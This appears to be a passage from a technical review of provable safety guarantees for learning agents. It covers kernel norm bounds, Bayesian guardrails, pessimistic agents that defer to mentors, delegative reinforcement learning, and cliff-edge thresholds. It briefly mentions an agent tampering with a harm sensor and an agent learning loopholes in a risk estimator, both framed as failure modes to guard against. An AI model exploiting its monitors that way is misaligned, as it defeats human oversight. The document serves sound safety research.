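The class of functions with norm at most B has infinite VC dimension when each function f labels a point safe if f is at least 0 there and unsafe otherwise. For any finite set of distinct points and any labelling of them, some weighted sum of Gaussian bumps has the right signs. If its norm exceeds B, multiplying the function by a small enough positive number brings the norm within the bound without changing the signs.

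But these functions may take only tiny values. With ℓ = 0.5, if a function of norm 2 has a positive value at 0 and the negative of that value at 0.25, the positive value can be at most 0.48. Larger differences between values at points this close require a larger norm.

A short argument turns this into a general limit. Suppose that functions of norm at most B can produce every combination of signs at n points, with values at least a away from zero. For any one combination, multiply each value by its sign and add up the results. The sum is at least n · a. By the reproducing property, it is also at most B times the norm of the sum of the n bumps, each multiplied by its sign. For at least one combination of signs, that norm is at most √n, so n · a ≤ B√n and

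n ≤ (B/a)²

With B = 2 and a = 0.5, n is at most 16. The *fat-shattering dimension* counts points in this way, requiring a minimum distance, whereas the VC dimension uses only signs. In *Approximation beats concentration?*, Belkin (2018) proves that for Gaussian and similarly smooth kernels, the fat-shattering dimension grows only like a power of the logarithm of B/a.

For a catastrophe guarantee, the agent only needs all the functions that fit its readings to have similar values, so it doesn't have to work out which one is true. With ℓ = 0.5, s at the midpoint between two exact readings is 0.17 when they are 0.5 apart and 0.028 when they are 0.2 apart. In the second case, infinitely many functions with norm at most 2 fit the readings, but they all lie within 0.06 of the prediction at the midpoint.

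In the interval theorem, by contrast, the class was simple but safety could change abruptly, so nothing about the hidden cell could be inferred from readings on either side of it.

More dimensions still make learning harder. In Belkin's results, the error shrinks like exp(−C · n^(1/d)) for n well-placed points in d dimensions, where C is a constant. If C were the same in every dimension, matching the accuracy of ten points on a line would take ten billion points in ten dimensions.

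### What the norm adds to a Lipschitz bound

A bound on the norm limits how sharply a function can turn as well as how steep it can be. Suppose the agent has exact readings of 1 at −0.25 and 0.25. With B = 2 and ℓ = 0.5, the slope is at most 4. If the agent knew only this slope limit, its lower bound at the midpoint would be 0, because the function could fall in a straight line from 1 to 0 and then rise again. A function with norm at most 2 can't turn that sharply, and the error bar based on the norm gives a lower bound of 0.75 at the midpoint.

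The table shows what a function needs to fall from 1 to 0 and return to 1 within a given width, with ℓ = 0.5.

| Width of the dip | Lipschitz constant, at least | Norm, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 36 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 3,500 |

Halving the width of a narrow dip doubles its slope but roughly quadruples the function's norm. A limit on the norm therefore rules out narrow dangerous regions, much like the minimum width that made intervals learnable.

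The advantage remains when readings are noisy. Fiedler, Menn and their co-authors propose an algorithm, LoSBO, that guarantees safety without using the norm. It certifies a new option x′ as safe from a reading y at x if y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, where E is the largest possible noise and h is the safety threshold. This rule is simpler, and it holds with certainty if L and E are correct. But it uses only one reading at a time, and it requires bounded noise, which rules out normally distributed noise.

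In the example, y − E is never above the true value of 1, so LoSBO's lower bound at the midpoint can never exceed 0, however many readings the agent takes at the two outer points. The error bars derived from the norm bound combine readings from both sides. With 100 noisy readings averaging 1 at each outer point, and with R = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, they give a lower bound of about 0.60 at the midpoint.

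An agent that relies only on L can also average nearby readings, as Liaw and Plaut's agent does within each box, but the average may be off by up to L times the width of the box. Chowdhury and Gopalan compare how much reward the two kinds of agent lose relative to always choosing the best option. In one dimension, the loss after T rounds grows like T^(2/3) with a Lipschitz assumption and like √T · (ln T)² with a Gaussian kernel. Ignoring constants, the second becomes smaller only after about 10^20 rounds, so these rates alone are no practical reason to prefer the norm.

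### What a norm bound excludes

No function with a jump has a finite norm under the Gaussian or Laplace kernel, because the kernel distance between two points shrinks to zero as they move together. The Gaussian kernel also excludes functions with kinks, since every function in its RKHS is infinitely differentiable. For example, a robot's distance to the nearer of two walls has a kink halfway between them. This distance function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but no norm bound B is large enough to include it under the Gaussian kernel.

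On a finite list of options, every pattern of values, even one with a jump, has a finite norm under the Gaussian kernel, but the norm can be very large. With ℓ = 0.5, a drop from 1 to −1 between options 0.01 apart needs a norm of 100. If the bound B is that large, the error bars are too wide to certify much.

Designers can choose a kernel that allows rougher functions. The Matérn kernels have a parameter that sets how many derivatives a function must have, and the Laplace kernel is a member of this family that allows kinks. The agent then needs more readings. With the Laplace kernel, ℓ = 0.5 and B = 1.5, the single reading f(0) = 1 no longer certifies x = 0.25, even with the tighter error bar. Keeping the Gaussian kernel but halving its length scale widens the error bar at that point by exactly the same amount. (The same function can also have a different norm under each kernel, so a value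 of B that is correct for one may be too small for another.)

The guarantee requires the true function to belong to the Gaussian kernel's RKHS, with a norm of at most B. This is stricter than requiring that functions in the RKHS can approximate the true function, since with enough bumps they can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Fiedler and colleagues warn that the guarantee's requirement can fail even if the designer picks the right type of kernel but the wrong length scale. A shorter length scale is safer in this respect because, as Belkin notes, the functions available with a wide Gaussian kernel are also available with a narrower one. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, a 2025 paper that derives the tightest possible error bars for one model of noise, still lists a wrong kernel and an unknown B among its limitations.

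## Can a prior over worlds replace smoothness?

An agent can also learn safely without measuring any distance between situations. In the Bayesian approach, the designer lists possible worlds, each a full account of which observations follow from which actions, and gives each a prior weight so that the weights add up to 1. After every observation, the agent raises the weight of the worlds that predicted it well and lowers the rest. It takes an action only if that action is safe in every world that still has enough weight. Otherwise it asks a mentor or abstains.

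This protects the agent as long as the true world is on the list and its weight stays above the cutoff. The agent can't check either condition, because it doesn't know which world is true. But if the true world is on the list, the designer can limit the chance that its weight ever falls below the cutoff.

### Why the true world keeps its weight

Let w be the current weight of the true world. Suppose an observation z has probability p(z) in the true world, and let q(z) be the average of its probabilities across all listed worlds, weighted by their current weights. Bayes' rule multiplies w by p(z)/q(z), so

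1/w_new = (1/w) · q(z)/p(z)

Since z comes from the true world, the expected value of 1/w_new is the sum of p(z) · (1/w) · q(z)/p(z) over all z that can occur. The p(z) factors cancel, leaving 1/w times a sum of q(z) that is at most 1. The inverse weight therefore never grows on average, whatever the agent does.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain the next step with a share whose price is 1/w. An investor buys it at the start and sells once the price has risen by a factor of 1/δ. If this happened with probability greater than δ, the investor would make a profit on average, which is impossible when the price never rises on average. In terms of weights, with w₀ for the prior weight and w_t for the weight after t observations,

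P(w_t < δ · w₀ for some t) ≤ δ

The bound holds over an infinitely long run, even if the observations are not independent. If the true world has a prior weight of 2^(−20), or about one in a million, and δ = 0.01, its weight stays above 9.5 × 10^(−9) forever with probability at least 99 percent.

No better general bound is possible. Suppose there are only two worlds, and a particular first observation has probability 0.01 in the true world and 1 in the other. In the true world, this observation occurs in one run out of a hundred, and it cuts the true world's weight almost exactly a hundredfold. If both worlds give the same probabilities to all later observations, the weight never recovers.

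### How many worlds the agent has to respect

Because the weights add up to 1, at most 1/α worlds can have a weight of α or more. This limits how many worlds the agent has to consult before it acts, but the limit grows quickly as the true world's prior weight shrinks.

| Prior weight of the true world | Cutoff α for δ = 0.01 | Most worlds above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 9.8 × 10^(−6) | 102,400 |
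| 2^(−20) | 9.5 × 10^(−9) | 105 million |
| 2^(−40) | 9.1 × 10^(−15) | 1.1 × 10^14 |
| 2^(−100) | 7.9 × 10^(−33) | 1.3 × 10^32 |

Evidence shortens the list. If an event has probability 0.5 in the true world and 0.6 in a rival with the same prior probability, the rival falls to the cutoff in the second row after about 900 observations on average. But evidence doesn't lower a rival's probability relative to the true world if the two differ only in situations the agent has never met.

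In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) suggest weighting candidates by simplicity, so that each extra bit in a candidate's shortest program halves its weight. Such a prior can cover every computable candidate. But they see no clear grounds for preferring one programming language over another, and the weights depend on that choice. A candidate that takes 20 bits in one language and 40 in another moves from the second row of the table to the third.

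### Bounding the chance of harm

Bengio and colleagues use the bound to build a guardrail, a check that accepts or rejects each action another system proposes. They compare it to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm among its members, it can never underestimate the danger, whereas following the majority could be fatal if the member with the correct theory is in the minority.

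In their theorem, the committee consists of the worlds with enough posterior weight. If the designer sets α below δ times the true world's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every proposed action,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm in any world above the cutoff

(Their committee can include a few more worlds, because they compare each world's weight only with the combined weight of that world and the worlds ranked above it.) The guardrail rejects an action if the right-hand side exceeds a limit C.

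This alone is not a catastrophe guarantee, since small risks add up. Over T rounds, the total chance of catastrophe is at most δ + T · C. To keep it to at most 2 percent over a million rounds with δ = 0.01, C has to be 10^(−8). A single surviving world that predicts a higher risk than that then blocks the action. The theorem also doesn't specify what the agent does after a rejection, so the agent still needs a harmless fallback or a mentor.

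They tested the guardrail on a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely worlds. The game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold, so an agent that pursued high rewards also risked an explosion. With α close to 0, as the theorem requires, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of a simpler guardrail that averages the predicted harm over all worlds and has no such guarantee.

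Taking the maximum has an advantage over averaging when no data can distinguish two worlds. Suppose harm counts in one world when it happens and in another when a sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, both worlds fit the observations equally well. With a small enough α, both stay in the set over which the maximum is taken, so if tampering with the sensor is harmful in the first world, the guardrail can block even the initial attempt.

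### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that also pursues rewards. The agent collects the most likely worlds until they cover a share β of the total weight, such as 99.9 percent, and picks the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of them. It asks the mentor for help when every policy is worth nothing in the worst case or, with some probability, when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

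Let E be any event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent, rather than the mentor, ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w₀)

where w₀ is the true world's prior weight and c depends on how hard E is to describe.

The proof uses a twin of the true world that is identical until E happens and then pays zero reward forever. Until E happens, both worlds make the same predictions, so the twin's weight stays at c times the true world's. The share-price argument shows that the true world's weight doesn't collapse, so the twin's doesn't either. While the twin is among the worlds the agent considers, any policy that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another policy or asks the mentor.

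The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, but β has to be very close to 1. For example, if w₀ = 2^(−20) and describing E takes ten more bits, then c is about 2^(−10), and a failure chance of 1 percent requires 1 − β to be about 9 × 10^(−12).

If the mentor never causes E, this is the strictest kind of catastrophe guarantee. It requires a countable list of worlds that contains both the true world and the twin, so the listed programs must have enough time and memory to recognize E. The true rewards must also stay above some positive minimum.

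The drawback of this safety is that the agent is generally reluctant to do anything new. The same proof applies if E is harmless or even beneficial, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent tends to wait for the mentor to go first. In the Heaven or Hell problem, it could enter Heaven only after the mentor had done so.

The agent can still outperform its mentor in familiar situations. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, and the agent learns to prefer the one that gives twice the reward. They prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that its chance of asking for help tends to zero, but they give no rate for either. They also measure performance from whatever situation the agent has ended up in, a standard that Plaut and colleagues reject for high-stakes uses. That weakness matters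 less here because a separate theorem covers catastrophes.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops the same idea for an agent with several mentors, which hands control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes optimizing risky. The paper proves that the agent's regret relative to the best mentor is sublinear, and that its own policy does not trigger any given simple event before a mentor does. It leaves computable approximations to future work.

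### Delegating to a safe advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives explicit rates for a much smaller problem, with finitely many states and actions and N hypotheses of equal prior weight. Each hypothesis specifies both how the world works and how the advisor, who plays the mentor's role, behaves. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, which Kosoy calls entering a trap. In every state, the advisor must also take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε.

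The agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action. If not, it delegates the choice to the advisor. It permanently discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below η.

As long as the true hypothesis remains, every action the agent takes is one the real advisor might take, so none enters a trap. Kosoy shows that with N hypotheses, the chance of discarding the true one is at most η(N − 1), averaged over the hypotheses. With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, this is 0.9 percent. The number of delegations is limited because each one provides at least roughly ηε of information about which hypothesis is true, and the initial uncertainty is only ln N. With ε = 0.1, this allows on the order of 23,000 delegations,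 however long the run lasts.

Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, so the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ). With the best choice of η, the agent's shortfall from an *optimal* policy, as a share of the highest possible reward, shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4). The advisor can therefore be bad at earning high rewards, as long as everything they do is safe. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent approaches its mentor's performance.

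The constants in Kosoy's bound are large. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, ε = 0.1, and a recoverable error loses about one round's reward. Even if the unspecified constant factor is 1, the bound on the shortfall falls to 1 percent only at a horizon of about 5 × 10^15 rounds.

### Imitation without rewards

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda apply the same reasoning to an agent that only has to copy its mentor, so its hypotheses are possible mentors instead of possible worlds. For each action, the agent finds the lowest probability that any plausible mentor model assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent queries the mentor with the remaining probability.

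If the mentor's true policy has prior weight w₀, it stays among the plausible models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w₀. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the cubes of the query probabilities, added up over an infinite run, have an expected total of at most

(number of actions) · (24/w₀ + 12) / α³

Queries therefore eventually become rare, but with two actions, w₀ = 2^(−20), and α = 0.01 · w₀, the bound is about 6 × 10^31, which is large enough to allow the agent to query in every round of any feasible run.

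In a simulation, the agent did far better than that. It recommended restaurants to three demanding clients, choosing from about half a million mentor models, with α = 10^(−14). Over 32,768 rounds, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it queried about 490 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

The safety theorem gives an equally weak numerical bound. It shows that an event that is extremely unlikely under the mentor is also unlikely under the agent. But with the values above, the bound over a million rounds is below 1 only if the event's probability under the mentor is less than about e^(−4 × 10^14).

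One remedy is to let the mentor act for a while first and treat the resulting weights as the new prior. If each step eliminates models holding half of the remaining weight, a weight of 2^(−20) comes close to 1 after about 20 steps. But Cohen and colleagues also describe a case, like that of the hidden dangerous input, where this barely helps. Many models match the mentor except that one differs in round 1, another in round 2 and so on, so each step eliminates just one of them.

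### A sharp threshold and a gentle curve

Suppose a surgical robot can drill to any of 100 depths, from 0.1 to 10 mm, and drilling deeper than 3 mm is fatal. Before drilling, it can ask a surgeon whether the planned depth is safe. A designer who expects a rule of the form "dangerous above some depth" can give each of the 100 possible rules a weight of 1 percent. The robot then asks whenever the remaining rules give different answers for the planned depth, which happens at most 99 times, and never makes a fatal error.

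This rule isn't Lipschitz continuous if depth can vary continuously, because the risk jumps from 0 to 1 at 3 mm. A designer who wrongly assumed that the risk changes by at most 0.1 per mm would see that drilling to 2.9 mm is safe and infer that drilling to 3.1 mm has a risk of at most 0.02.

Suppose instead that no depth is fatal, but the risk goes up or down by one in a million from each depth to the next, in a pattern as irregular as coin tosses. The risk's Lipschitz constant is only 0.00001 per mm, so one accurate reading determines the risk at every depth to within 0.0001. This case is hard for a prior that favours short descriptions, because the pattern takes about 100 bits to describe. Its prior weight is therefore around 2^(−100), and the agent needs a correspondingly small cutoff.

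The main problem is the simpler worlds that this cutoff allows. A world where the risk is negligible, except that drilling to 4.7 mm is fatal, might take only 20 bits to describe. Readings at other depths aren't evidence against it, and there is a similar world for every other depth. So the agent has to ask about all 100 depths, whereas an agent that knew L would need one reading.

Such exceptions also make the agent overcautious when the true rule is simple. Suppose the designer replaces the list of 100 threshold rules with a prior over all short descriptions, in which the 3 mm rule takes ten bits and each exception takes ten more. For δ = 0.01, the cutoff is 9.8 × 10^(−6). Even when the true rule has nearly all the weight, a version with one fatal exception at an untested depth has a weight of about 0.001. This is above the cutoff, so the agent asks before drilling there. Bengio and colleagues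 list this overcaution as an open problem, since some simple theories that treat harmless actions as harmful can fit any amount of data.

A prior does not avoid the interval theorem either. With a million rounds, the proof places the danger in one of about 31,600 cells. If each cell has the same prior weight, the agent has to treat them all as possibly dangerous and ask in every new cell until it finds the dangerous one, which takes about 15,800 queries on average and up to 31,600. A prior that favours some cells reduces the number of queries only if the danger is in one of those cells, in which case the prior plays the same role as a minimum width for intervals.

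### What the designer must know, compute and get right

| | Smooth risk with a mentor | Known safe start | Prior over worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer supplies | an embedding and a class of mentor policies | a safe option and a bound L or B | a list of worlds with weights, and a cutoff |
| Before acting, the agent computes | the distance to the nearest stored case | a lower bound on safety | predictions of all worlds above the cutoff |
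| The bound becomes weak if | the embedding has many dimensions | L or B is large | the true world has a tiny weight |

A prior has the advantage that it requires no measure of similarity. It can cover worlds whose rules change over time, and Kosoy's bound doesn't grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues name two difficulties that their own approach avoids. The prior has to contain the true world or an approximation of it, and the agent has to be able to compute the posterior weights, at least roughly. A finite list of worlds meets both requirements but is unrealistic for many uses. (They still need a class that contains the mentor's policy, so they don't avoid the first difficulty entirely.)

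Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only for very simple lists of worlds. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator is computable if its models are programs that run in linear time, though it may have to run an enormous number of them. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the weights and to search for the most alarming plausible world. The theorem doesn't allow for errors in these estimates, so it no longer applies as it stands. Bengio and colleagues also warn that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

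The designer also has to choose α without knowing the true world's prior weight. A modest error is tolerable. If the weight is half what the designer assumed, the failure chance rises from 1 to 2 percent, much as Plaut and colleagues' damage bound doubles if L does. But if the true world's description is ten bits longer than expected, the failure chance grows about 1,000-fold, which makes the bound useless.

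If the true world is missing from the list, there is no bound. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a coin is fair but the agent considers only two biased coins. Suppose these land heads 60 and 40 percent of the time. After 144 tosses, it is not unusual to have 12 more heads than tails, which gives odds of 130 to 1 in favour of the 60 percent coin. A later surplus of tails reverses the odds, and the agent swings forever between near-certainty in one false theory and in the other. If a deadly action is safe in every listed world, the agent takes it without asking.

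More recent work tries to make the list easier to get right. *SafeCommit* (2026), a method for certifying the actions of agents that rely on stored memories, needs only worlds that differ in whether an action is safe, so a designer can leave out irrelevant detail. The method still fails if nobody proposed the relevant world, and better calibration can't fix that. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses hypotheses that can leave part of the world unspecified. The agent assumes the worst about that part and chooses the policy with the best guaranteed value. These hypotheses are easier to supply than complete descriptions, but what they do specify still has to be true.

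### Gaussian processes, a prior made of smoothness

A designer can also build smoothness into the prior. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. Its kernel determines the correlation between the values at any two points. With a Gaussian kernel of length scale ℓ = 0.5, values at points 0.25 apart have a correlation of 0.88, so functions that differ sharply between such points are unlikely.

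This prior makes steep slopes unlikely but sets no fixed limit L. The slope at any given point is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/ℓ = 2. Its magnitude exceeds 4 with a probability of about 5 percent, and exceeds 10 with a probability of about 6 in 10 million.

A function drawn from a Gaussian process almost never has a finite RKHS norm, even though the process and a bound on that norm lead to the same formulas for the prediction m(x) and the uncertainty s(x). The smallest-norm function that matches the drawn function at n points has a squared norm distributed like the sum of the squares of n independent standard normal variables, which is n on average. The drawn function must have at least this norm, so its norm is at least about 10 for 100 points and about 100 for 10,000. Since n can be as large as one likes, the norm is infinite with probability 1.

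The two assumptions therefore describe almost entirely different functions, and a guarantee under one doesn't carry over to the other. The posterior-weight bound doesn't apply to a Gaussian process either, because the process spreads its probability over uncountably many functions and gives each one a prior weight of zero.

The conflict is milder on a finite list of options. With 100 options, a bound of B = 2 excludes practically every function the process generates, while B = 12 includes more than 99 percent of them.

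The guarantees also differ in which functions they cover. If the Gaussian process prior is correct, the true value at a point chosen in advance lies within 2.6 · s(x) of the prediction with 99 percent probability. With a norm bound of B = 2 and the noise level in the earlier example, the error bar grows to 7.6 · s(x), though it covers all points and rounds at once. The narrower bar's 99 percent is an average over functions drawn from the prior, so the bar may fail most of the time for a particular function. The wider bar holds with 99 percent probability for every function within the norm bound.

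## Which distance makes risk smooth, and what happens at sudden thresholds?

A guarantee that assumes smooth risk depends on how the agent measures distance between inputs. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a doctor who can safely ignore a spot of 3 mm on an X-ray can probably ignore one of 3.1 mm too, as long as it is equally dense and in the same place. But if the risk rises abruptly above 3 mm, an embedding that treats size as a single number still places the two spots close together, and local generalization may fail. Plaut and colleagues respond that a more nuanced embedding would represent the two spots as dissimilar.

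This is true, but such an embedding exists for any risk, so we learn almost nothing about the world from its existence. The embedding is useful only if the agent can measure the distance before it knows the risk.

### An embedding that always works

Let r(x) be the risk in situation x, and define a new distance by adding the difference in risk to the old distance:

d_new(x, x′) = ‖x − x′‖ + |r(x) − r(x′)|

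The difference in risk can't exceed the new distance, because that difference is one of the two terms added to get the distance. Under this distance, every risk function is Lipschitz with L = 1, even one with many jumps. If ignoring a 3 mm spot has a risk of 0.001 and ignoring a 3.1 mm spot has a risk of 0.9, the two spots are now about 1 apart instead of 0.1.

A similar trick works for local generalization. Suppose the designer adds a coordinate that equals 1 where the mentor orders further tests and 0 where the mentor ignores the spot. Any two situations in which the mentor acts differently are then at least 1 apart. Copying the wrong action can lower the probability of safety by at most 1, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Local generalization therefore holds with L = 1 for every risk function and every mentor with a fixed policy.

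An agent that could use this embedding could avoid the near-certain catastrophe in the interval theorem, because the extra coordinate makes the same problem satisfy local generalization. When an input landed in the hidden cell and the learner proposed action 0, every stored case with action 0 would be at least 1 away, so the agent would ask for help. But to compute that distance, the agent would already have to know what the mentor does in the hidden cell, which is what it needs to ask about.

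Local generalization is therefore a claim about the world that could be false only when the agent can compute the distance using only its observations. Plaut and colleagues note that the more common Lipschitz assumption raises the same questions, so the problem also applies to SafeOpt and other methods that use that assumption.

Designers who know where a threshold lies can build it into the distance. For the X-rays, they could add a coordinate that records whether the spot is larger than 3 mm. The agent would then never treat an answer about a spot below the threshold as evidence about one above it. Designers can also add a coordinate for a threshold they only suspect, but each added coordinate makes the agent ask more often. Twenty independent yes-or-no coordinates split the space into about a million parts, and the agent has to ask separately in each part it visits.

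### Measuring familiarity without an embedding

Plaut and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that the agent never uses the embedding directly. They assume that a suitable embedding exists and that the agent can query an *oracle*, a subroutine that returns the one distance its familiarity test needs. They argue that detecting unfamiliar situations is hard but easier than constructing the embedding.

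The agent needs only a yes-or-no answer for the test, not a distance. An experienced radiologist may be able to give such an answer about a scan without being able to list the features that led to it.

However, the oracle has to be right at the thresholds. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, it has to treat spots of 3 and 3.01 mm as unfamiliar to each other, although the two images look the same to almost anyone. A method that flags unusual images wouldn't separate them, because neither image is unusual. To separate them reliably, the oracle needs some information about where the risk changes.

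In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues list the need for perfectly computed distances as a limitation and compare it to needing a perfect out-of-distribution detector, a method that scores how unfamiliar an input is. In the earlier two-dimensional example with a million rounds, the learner made up to 30 wrong proposals, each causing at most 0.01 damage. If an imperfect oracle wrongly passed one in a hundred of these, and each of those mistakes caused the full damage of 1, the damage bound would roughly double, from 0.3 to 0.6.

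Over 10^12 rounds, the number of wrong proposals rises to 300, so the same oracle adds 3 to a bound that would otherwise be 0.03. A longer run no longer makes the guarantee stronger unless the oracle's error rate shrinks faster than the number of wrong proposals grows.

### The price of a cliff edge

A cliff edge is a place where a small change in the situation causes a large jump in risk. Suppose the risk of ignoring a spot rises from 0.001 at 3 mm to 0.9 at 3.01 mm. Strictly speaking, this risk is Lipschitz continuous, with a constant of

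L = (0.9 − 0.001) / 0.01 ≈ 90 per mm

If the agent may add at most 0.01 to the risk when it copies an answer, it can copy only from a spot whose size is within 0.01/90, or about 0.0001 mm, of the new spot's. Covering all sizes from 0 to 10 mm at that spacing could take 90,000 questions for each action. If the risk rose by the same amount over a full millimetre, L would be about 0.9 and 900 questions would be enough.

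Almost all of the 90,000 questions are unnecessary, since the risk is steep only between 3 and 3.01 mm. But L is set by the point where risk is steepest, and an agent that doesn't know where that is must be equally careful everywhere.

The mentor-based algorithm doesn't use L to choose ε, so the cliff would weaken its guarantee rather than lead to these extra queries. In the earlier one-dimensional example with a million rounds, raising L from 1 to 90 raises the damage bound from about 0.09 to 8.5, which makes the bound useless.

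Changing the units doesn't help either. If the designer counts 1 mm as 90 units, L falls to 1 and the damage bound is small again. But the range of sizes grows from 10 units to 900, and the agent may need up to 900,000 familiarity queries for each action in a run of only a million rounds.

### How measurement error smooths the risk

Agents usually see a reading of a quantity and not its exact value. Suppose the size readings have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, and nothing else is known about a spot's size. A reading of 3 mm could then come from a spot on either side of the cliff. The risk *given the reading* is an average over the possible true sizes, and this average changes gradually. Its steepest slope is

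(0.9 − 0.001) / (0.2 · √(2π)) ≈ 1.8 per mm

This is a fiftieth of the original slope. The table shows how the slope depends on the standard deviation of the error.

| Measurement error | Steepest slope, per mm | Distance over which risk changes by at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90 | 0.0001 mm |
| 0.02 mm | 18 | 0.0006 mm |
| 0.1 mm | 3.6 | 0.003 mm |
| 0.2 mm | 1.8 | 0.006 mm |

A more precise instrument therefore makes the smoothness assumption harder to satisfy, even though it makes patients safer. Measurement error spreads the danger to readings that would be harmless if they were exact, without removing any of it. With an error of 0.2 mm, ignoring a spot that reads 2.8 mm has a risk of about 14 percent, and ignoring one that reads 2.6 mm still has a risk of about 2 percent.

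The figure of 1.8 also depends on knowing nothing else about the sizes. Suppose all spots are either 2 mm or 4 mm wide, in equal numbers. A reading slightly below 3 mm then almost certainly comes from a small spot, and one slightly above from a large spot. The steepest slope is now about 11 per mm, six times as high. (This rarely matters in practice, because only about 3 in 100,000 readings fall between 2.8 and 3.2 mm.)

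The error also has to vary from one patient to the next. If a machine always reads exactly 0.2 mm too high, the risk changes just as sharply, but at a reading of 3.2 mm instead of 3 mm.

### Margins in nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers call this problem a *cliff edge effect*. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022), it occurs when a small change in a parameter or input abruptly moves a facility from one state to another and causes severely abnormal conditions. For example, a flood that stops just below the floor of a generator room may do no damage, but one a few centimetres higher could cut off the power that cools the reactor.

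Engineers try to find such thresholds and keep the plant well away from them, rather than assume there are none. The IAEA's design standard for nuclear power plants requires enough margin to protect important equipment against the external hazards considered in the design and to avoid cliff edge effects. For equipment that provides the last protection against a large or early release of radioactive material, the margin must also cover natural hazards more severe than those considered in the design. A draft IAEA safety guide has engineers study these more extreme events to evaluate the margins and identify potential cliff edges.

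The same idea can help an agent that learns from a mentor. Suppose ordering further tests has a risk of 0.001 whatever the spot's size, while ignoring the spot has a risk of 0.001 up to 3 mm and 0.9 from 3.01 mm. A mentor who knows the exact threshold might ignore every spot up to 3 mm and order tests for anything larger. If the agent copies "ignore" from a 3 mm spot to a 3.01 mm spot, it adds about 0.9 to the risk, so local generalization requires L ≈ 90.

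A more cautious mentor orders tests for everything above 2 mm. Between 2 and 3 mm, both actions are equally safe, so copying the wrong one does no harm. The agent can only do harm by copying "ignore" from a spot of at most 2 mm to one larger than 3 mm, and those spots differ by more than 1 mm. Local generalization therefore holds with L ≈ 0.9, even though the risk is as steep as before. If the agent's familiarity limit is 1 mm or less, its mistakes do no harm.

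Both mentors are equally safe when they act themselves, but the cautious one is much safer to copy. Requiring only that the mentor be safe misses this difference. The mentor also has to leave a margin before the cliff, which a skilled mentor who works close to the limit may not do.

However, the margin must add almost no risk. If further tests had a risk of 0.003, the cautious mentor would no longer be optimal between 2 and 3 mm. Local generalization would then fail at 2 mm, and each wrong copy could cause a loss of 0.002, however small the agent made ε.

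Margins lower L by widening the gap between safe and dangerous situations. Reducing the height of the jump in risk also lowers L. Suppose a second doctor reviews every spot the first one ignores and catches 99 out of 100 dangerous ones. The risk above the threshold falls from 0.9 to about 0.01, and L falls from 90 to about 0.9 without any margin.

This works only if the second check doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. If both doctors look at the same blurred image, they may overlook the same spots. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists independence between levels of protection and adequate margins among the lessons of the Fukushima Daiichi accident.

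Engineers can calculate when water would reach a plant's generators without having to flood the plant. But the learning agent studied by Plaut and colleagues sees only the mentor's answers, so it can't tell whether there is a sudden threshold or how far the mentor stays from it.

SafeOpt relies less on margins because it keeps extending its certified region towards the border of safety. If its Lipschitz constant is too small to account for an unobserved sudden drop in safety, it can certify an option beyond the drop and try it.

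### Contact and friction in robots

Robots encounter sudden thresholds whenever they touch something. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) describes a block that touches the ground at one corner. The block falls to the left if its centre of mass is slightly left of that corner, and to the right if it is slightly right.

This cliff develops gradually. A cube with 10 cm sides, the size in their experiments, takes about a second to fall flat if it starts at rest on one edge, tilted 0.01 degrees from perfect balance. Two cubes tilted by this amount in opposite directions start 0.02 degrees apart but land on different faces. The tilt grows by about 7 percent in each simulation step of about 7 milliseconds, which compounds to more than a 10,000-fold increase over a second. A modest Lipschitz constant for each step can therefore produce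 a very large one for the outcome.

When a falling object hits the ground, its velocity changes almost instantly, even within a single step. To test how this affects neural networks that learn to predict motion, Parmar and colleagues simulated thousands of die rolls at three levels of ground stiffness and trained separate networks for each level. Stiffer ground makes any prediction from noisy measurements less accurate, even one made with the exact simulator. But the networks' training error grew nearly twice as fast with stiffness as the simulator's error. For long-term predictions, the stiffest ground reduced the value of the data about 100-fold.

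One explanation for part of the difficulty at sudden thresholds is that deep learning tends to fit the smoothest curve through the data. At a cliff edge, a curve that is too smooth can underestimate the danger on one side.

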